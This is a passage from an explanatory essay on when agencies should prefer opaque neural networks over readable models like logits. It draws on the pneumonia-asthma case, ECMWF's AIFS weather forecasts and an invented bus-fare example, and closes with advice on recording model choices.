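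The readable additive model was also accurate, with an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for LogitBoost, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The researchers did not refit the original neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put it at about 0.86, level with the readable model.

Doctors can repair such a model by changing one curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model lowers the log odds of death by 0.3 for patients with asthma. A patient with asthma whose risk is otherwise average has a predicted risk of 8.3%. If the doctors change the −0.3 to +0.3, the prediction rises to 14.1%. They can't determine from the data whether +0.3 is right, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care. Reading the model shows them which value to question, but they have to use their own judgement to choose a new one.

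The repaired model would probably score worse on held-out patients, because those patients received the same intensive care. A hospital that chose by accuracy alone would therefore keep the dangerous version. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under normal care, and the model predicts that correctly.

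Defenders of opaque models blame this on the question rather than the network. The records describe deaths after treatment, so they cannot show who would be safe without it, however the model is displayed. The defenders are right, and the same problem affects the repaired model, since all its other curves reflect the care that patients received. But knowing about this weakness doesn't tell a doctor which patients are in danger, and the researchers found out about asthma by reading a rule.

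This advantage shrinks in larger models. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs. The additive model again matched LogitBoost (AUC 0.783 versus 0.784), but it had more than 4,000 terms. A doctor could read the main reasons for one patient's score but could hardly check every curve for another pattern like the one for asthma.

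### Weather forecasts from a neural network

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves the national weather services of its member countries, uses neural networks every day. Its older system, the IFS, solves physical equations. In February 2025, ECMWF added the AIFS, a neural network trained on records of past weather. In July 2025, it added a second version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes (ECMWF, 2025). It upgraded both versions on 12 May 2026, and the 51-forecast version now forecasts 15 days ahead, four times a day (ECMWF, 2026).

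Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AIFS beat the IFS on most measures, typically with 5% to 15% less error in the medium range. Its rain forecasts were about 10% better, so it could predict rain half a day to a day further ahead with the same accuracy. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new version forecasts wave height with about 10% less error than the IFS.

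Forecasters can trust these figures because they soon see what the weather was. The network runs four times a day, which makes about 1,460 sets of global forecasts a year, and forecasters can check each set against the actual weather within 15 days. ECMWF publishes the error statistics, and a committee from its member countries reviews them every year. A forecast also doesn't change the weather, so nobody has to ask what would have happened without it.

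The same checks show that the network tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, though it predicts their paths better than the IFS. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three other networks, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on weather more extreme than anything in the networks' training data for that place and month. In 2020 there were about 163,000 such heat records across the grid they used, along with 33,000 cold and 53,000 wind records.

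Most of the networks beat ECMWF's physics-based model over the whole year, but the physics-based model was better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The networks predicted as if there were a soft cap on their values, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Testing only on days when records fell could favour a model that predicts extremes too often, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at the occasions on which each model forecast a record, and the physics-based model still did better. They did not test the AIFS, but a weather service has good reason to check it for the same fault before relying on it alone for heat warnings.

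The network can also become less accurate when its inputs change. It starts each forecast from the IFS's estimate of the current weather. ECMWF planned a 2026 change to how it makes that estimate, and Clare and colleagues report that in tests the change raised the old network's temperature errors by up to 20%. That could have eliminated its advantage over the IFS. ECMWF retrained the network on data from the new system, which fixed the problem except for a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic.

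ECMWF has had less success so far with forecasts for two to six weeks ahead. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), an experimental network for this range matches the overall skill of the physics-based system. Skill at this range comes largely from events that happen only a few times a year, so one year of forecasts is not enough to test the network fully. ECMWF therefore kept the years 2007 to 2011 out of the training data for testing.

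ECMWF had no model as readable as a logit to give up. Meteorologists know the equations in the IFS, but no one can follow all its calculations for a single forecast. ECMWF still runs the IFS alongside the network, which works on a coarser grid and needs the IFS for its starting data. The case is good evidence that people can rely on a model without a stated mechanism if they test it constantly and keep an alternative running.

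### When the opaque model should win

The two cases suggest when an agency should choose the opaque model, assuming that the law allows it.

An agency should choose the opaque model only if it needs just a prediction, as weather forecasters do. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen to patients without hospital care.

Conditions should be stable, or the agency should be able to notice a change and refit the model before the errors do much harm. ECMWF could retrain its network because it tested the new inputs before using them.

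People should see the outcomes quickly and often, so that they can find the model's faults by watching it fail. This is the best substitute for reading the model, but it works only if the outcomes would reveal the fault. If a hospital sends a patient with asthma home and the patient dies, staff may notice the fault, but if it admits everyone with asthma, asthma will keep looking harmless in the records.

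The network's extra accuracy should prevent enough harm to justify using the network and checking it. But the risk of serious harm can also be a reason to avoid an opaque model. If one hidden fault could kill people before anyone noticed it, the agency should give more weight to finding faults in advance. The network is a better choice when the harm comes from many moderate errors, as with crowded buses, than when it could come from a single disaster.

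Finally, the network should still be more accurate when compared fairly with the best readable model the agency can build. In the pneumonia project, the network's lead over a plain logistic regression looked decisive on one data set, but a better readable model probably closed the gap on the other.

| Condition | Weather up to 15 days ahead | Pneumonia admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Only a prediction is needed | Yes | No, because treatment changes the risk |
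| Conditions are stable | Mostly, but not for records or changed inputs | Only while hospitals treat patients as before |
| Outcomes arrive quickly | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, but not for the care a patient didn't get |
| Errors are costly | Yes | Yes |
| The gap survives fair testing | Yes, typically 5% to 15% less error | Probably not, given the 2015 additive model |

An agency shouldn't simply count the conditions it meets, because some matter more than others. If it needs to know the effect of an action, a large accuracy gap and quick outcomes can't make up for a model that doesn't estimate that effect. A lack of quick outcomes is easier to remedy, for instance by running the network alongside the logit for a year before anyone relies on it.

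### One data set, three uses

In this invented example, residents of a city have shared three years of trips through a phone app. Each record gives the time and cost of the trip by bus and by car, the route, the weather, any large events nearby, and what the traveller chose. Scaled up to the whole city, the records represent 200,000 trips a week, half of them by bus at a $2 fare. An analyst spends equal effort on a logit and a neural network, and the network predicts ordinary weeks better.

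Each week, a bus depot must decide which of the next week's 1,000 departures should get a second bus. On 26 weeks of data not used to train either model, the logit would have led to 60 wrong decisions a week and the network to 40. A wrong decision costs $150 on average, in wasted driving or stranded passengers. The network would save 20 × $150 × 52 = $156,000 a year, but running and checking it would cost $50,000 a year more than the logit. Keeping enough spare buses to match the network's service with the logit would cost $90,000.

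The depot should use the network, and nobody there needs to know why it predicts a crowd on the 8:15. Next week's fares and routes will be the same as this week's, staff will see every mistake within days, and no single mistake would be a disaster.

**Appraising a fare rise.** The council is considering raising the fare from $2 to $3. Eighteen months ago, the city raised its suburban fare from $1.75 to $2, which was already the fare elsewhere. The analyst refits both models to the records from before that change and uses them to forecast its effect. Suburban bus trips fell by 2.1% relative to other routes, and the logit forecasts a fall of 1.8%. Twenty networks, trained from different random starting weights, give forecasts ranging from a fall of 5% to a rise of 2%, with an average fall of 1.1%.

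The analyst chooses the logit. With the coefficients from the car-and-bus example, it forecasts that a $3 fare would lose about 7,500 of the 100,000 weekly bus trips and bring in $77,500 more a week. That forecast uses a cost coefficient of −0.15. If the coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from −0.12 to −0.18, the loss would be between 6,000 and 9,000 trips. A council willing to lose up to 10,000 trips would make the same decision anywhere in that range. But one past rise of 25 cents is weak evidence about a rise of a dollar, so the analyst should tell the council that the actual loss could fall outside that range.

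**Explaining why bus use fell.** Over the past year, weekly bus trips fell from 114,000 to 100,000, and councillors want to know why. The fare didn't change, but people made 10,000 fewer trips of all kinds because more of them worked from home. Roadworks added five minutes to bus trips on routes that carry 40% of travellers, and cheaper fuel cut the cost of a car trip by 50 cents. The analyst starts with last year's values in the logit and changes them one at a time.

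| Change during the year | Effect on weekly bus trips |
|---|---|
| Fewer trips of all kinds | −5,300 |
| Slower buses on routes with roadworks | −3,000 |
| Cheaper driving | −3,700 |
| Not explained by the logit | −2,000 |
| Total | −14,000 |

The same calculation could be done with the network, but its estimate of the effect of the roadworks varies from 500 to 6,500 trips across the twenty runs. The logit's estimate varies less but could still be wrong, so the analyst also compares the routes directly. Bus trips fell by 17% on the routes with roadworks and by 9% on the others, while the logit implies falls of 14% and 8%. The roadworks probably drove passengers away, perhaps more than the logit suggests, because people dislike delays they can't predict.

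The analyst should show the council this table and the comparison of routes, and leave the network out. Councillors can dispute each line of the table, and they could act on one of the lines, for example by giving buses priority around the roadworks. The network's greater accuracy in ordinary weeks was worth $156,000 a year to the depot, but the council could learn nothing from it about fares or roadworks.

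### What to record

Rudin suggests two rules that governments could adopt for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model whenever an interpretable model performs as well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. An agency can follow the weaker rule without waiting for a law, by writing a page like this when it makes its choice:

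- **Purpose:** To decide a week ahead which departures need a second bus, with current fares and routes.
- **Accuracy gap:** Over 26 unseen weeks, 40 wrong decisions a week with the network and 60 with the best logit the analyst could build.
- **Value of the gap:** $156,000 a year, for $50,000 in extra costs.
- **Reason for the choice:** The depot needs only a prediction, and staff see mistakes within days. They can overrule the network.
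- **What would reverse it:** The network's lead averages fewer than seven wrong decisions a week over two months, or the city changes its fares, its routes or the app that supplies the data.

The figure is seven because the network has to prevent about 6.4 wrong decisions a week to pay for itself ($50,000 / 52 / $150). The depot has to keep running the logit to measure the network's lead over it, which also gives the depot a fallback. A change to the app is on the list because a model can lose accuracy when its inputs change, even if travellers behave as before.

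The agency should set the conditions for reversing the choice before the model goes into use, when nobody's career or contract depends on it yet. It should also record choices in favour of the logit. In the fare appraisal, for example, the analyst might agree to reconsider if networks forecast the next two fare changes better than the logit.

Recording the model's purpose also protects people who use it later. Two years on, someone may use the depot's very accurate model of bus use to predict the effect of a $3 fare. The model will produce a number, but they can check the record and see that nobody chose the model for that purpose.
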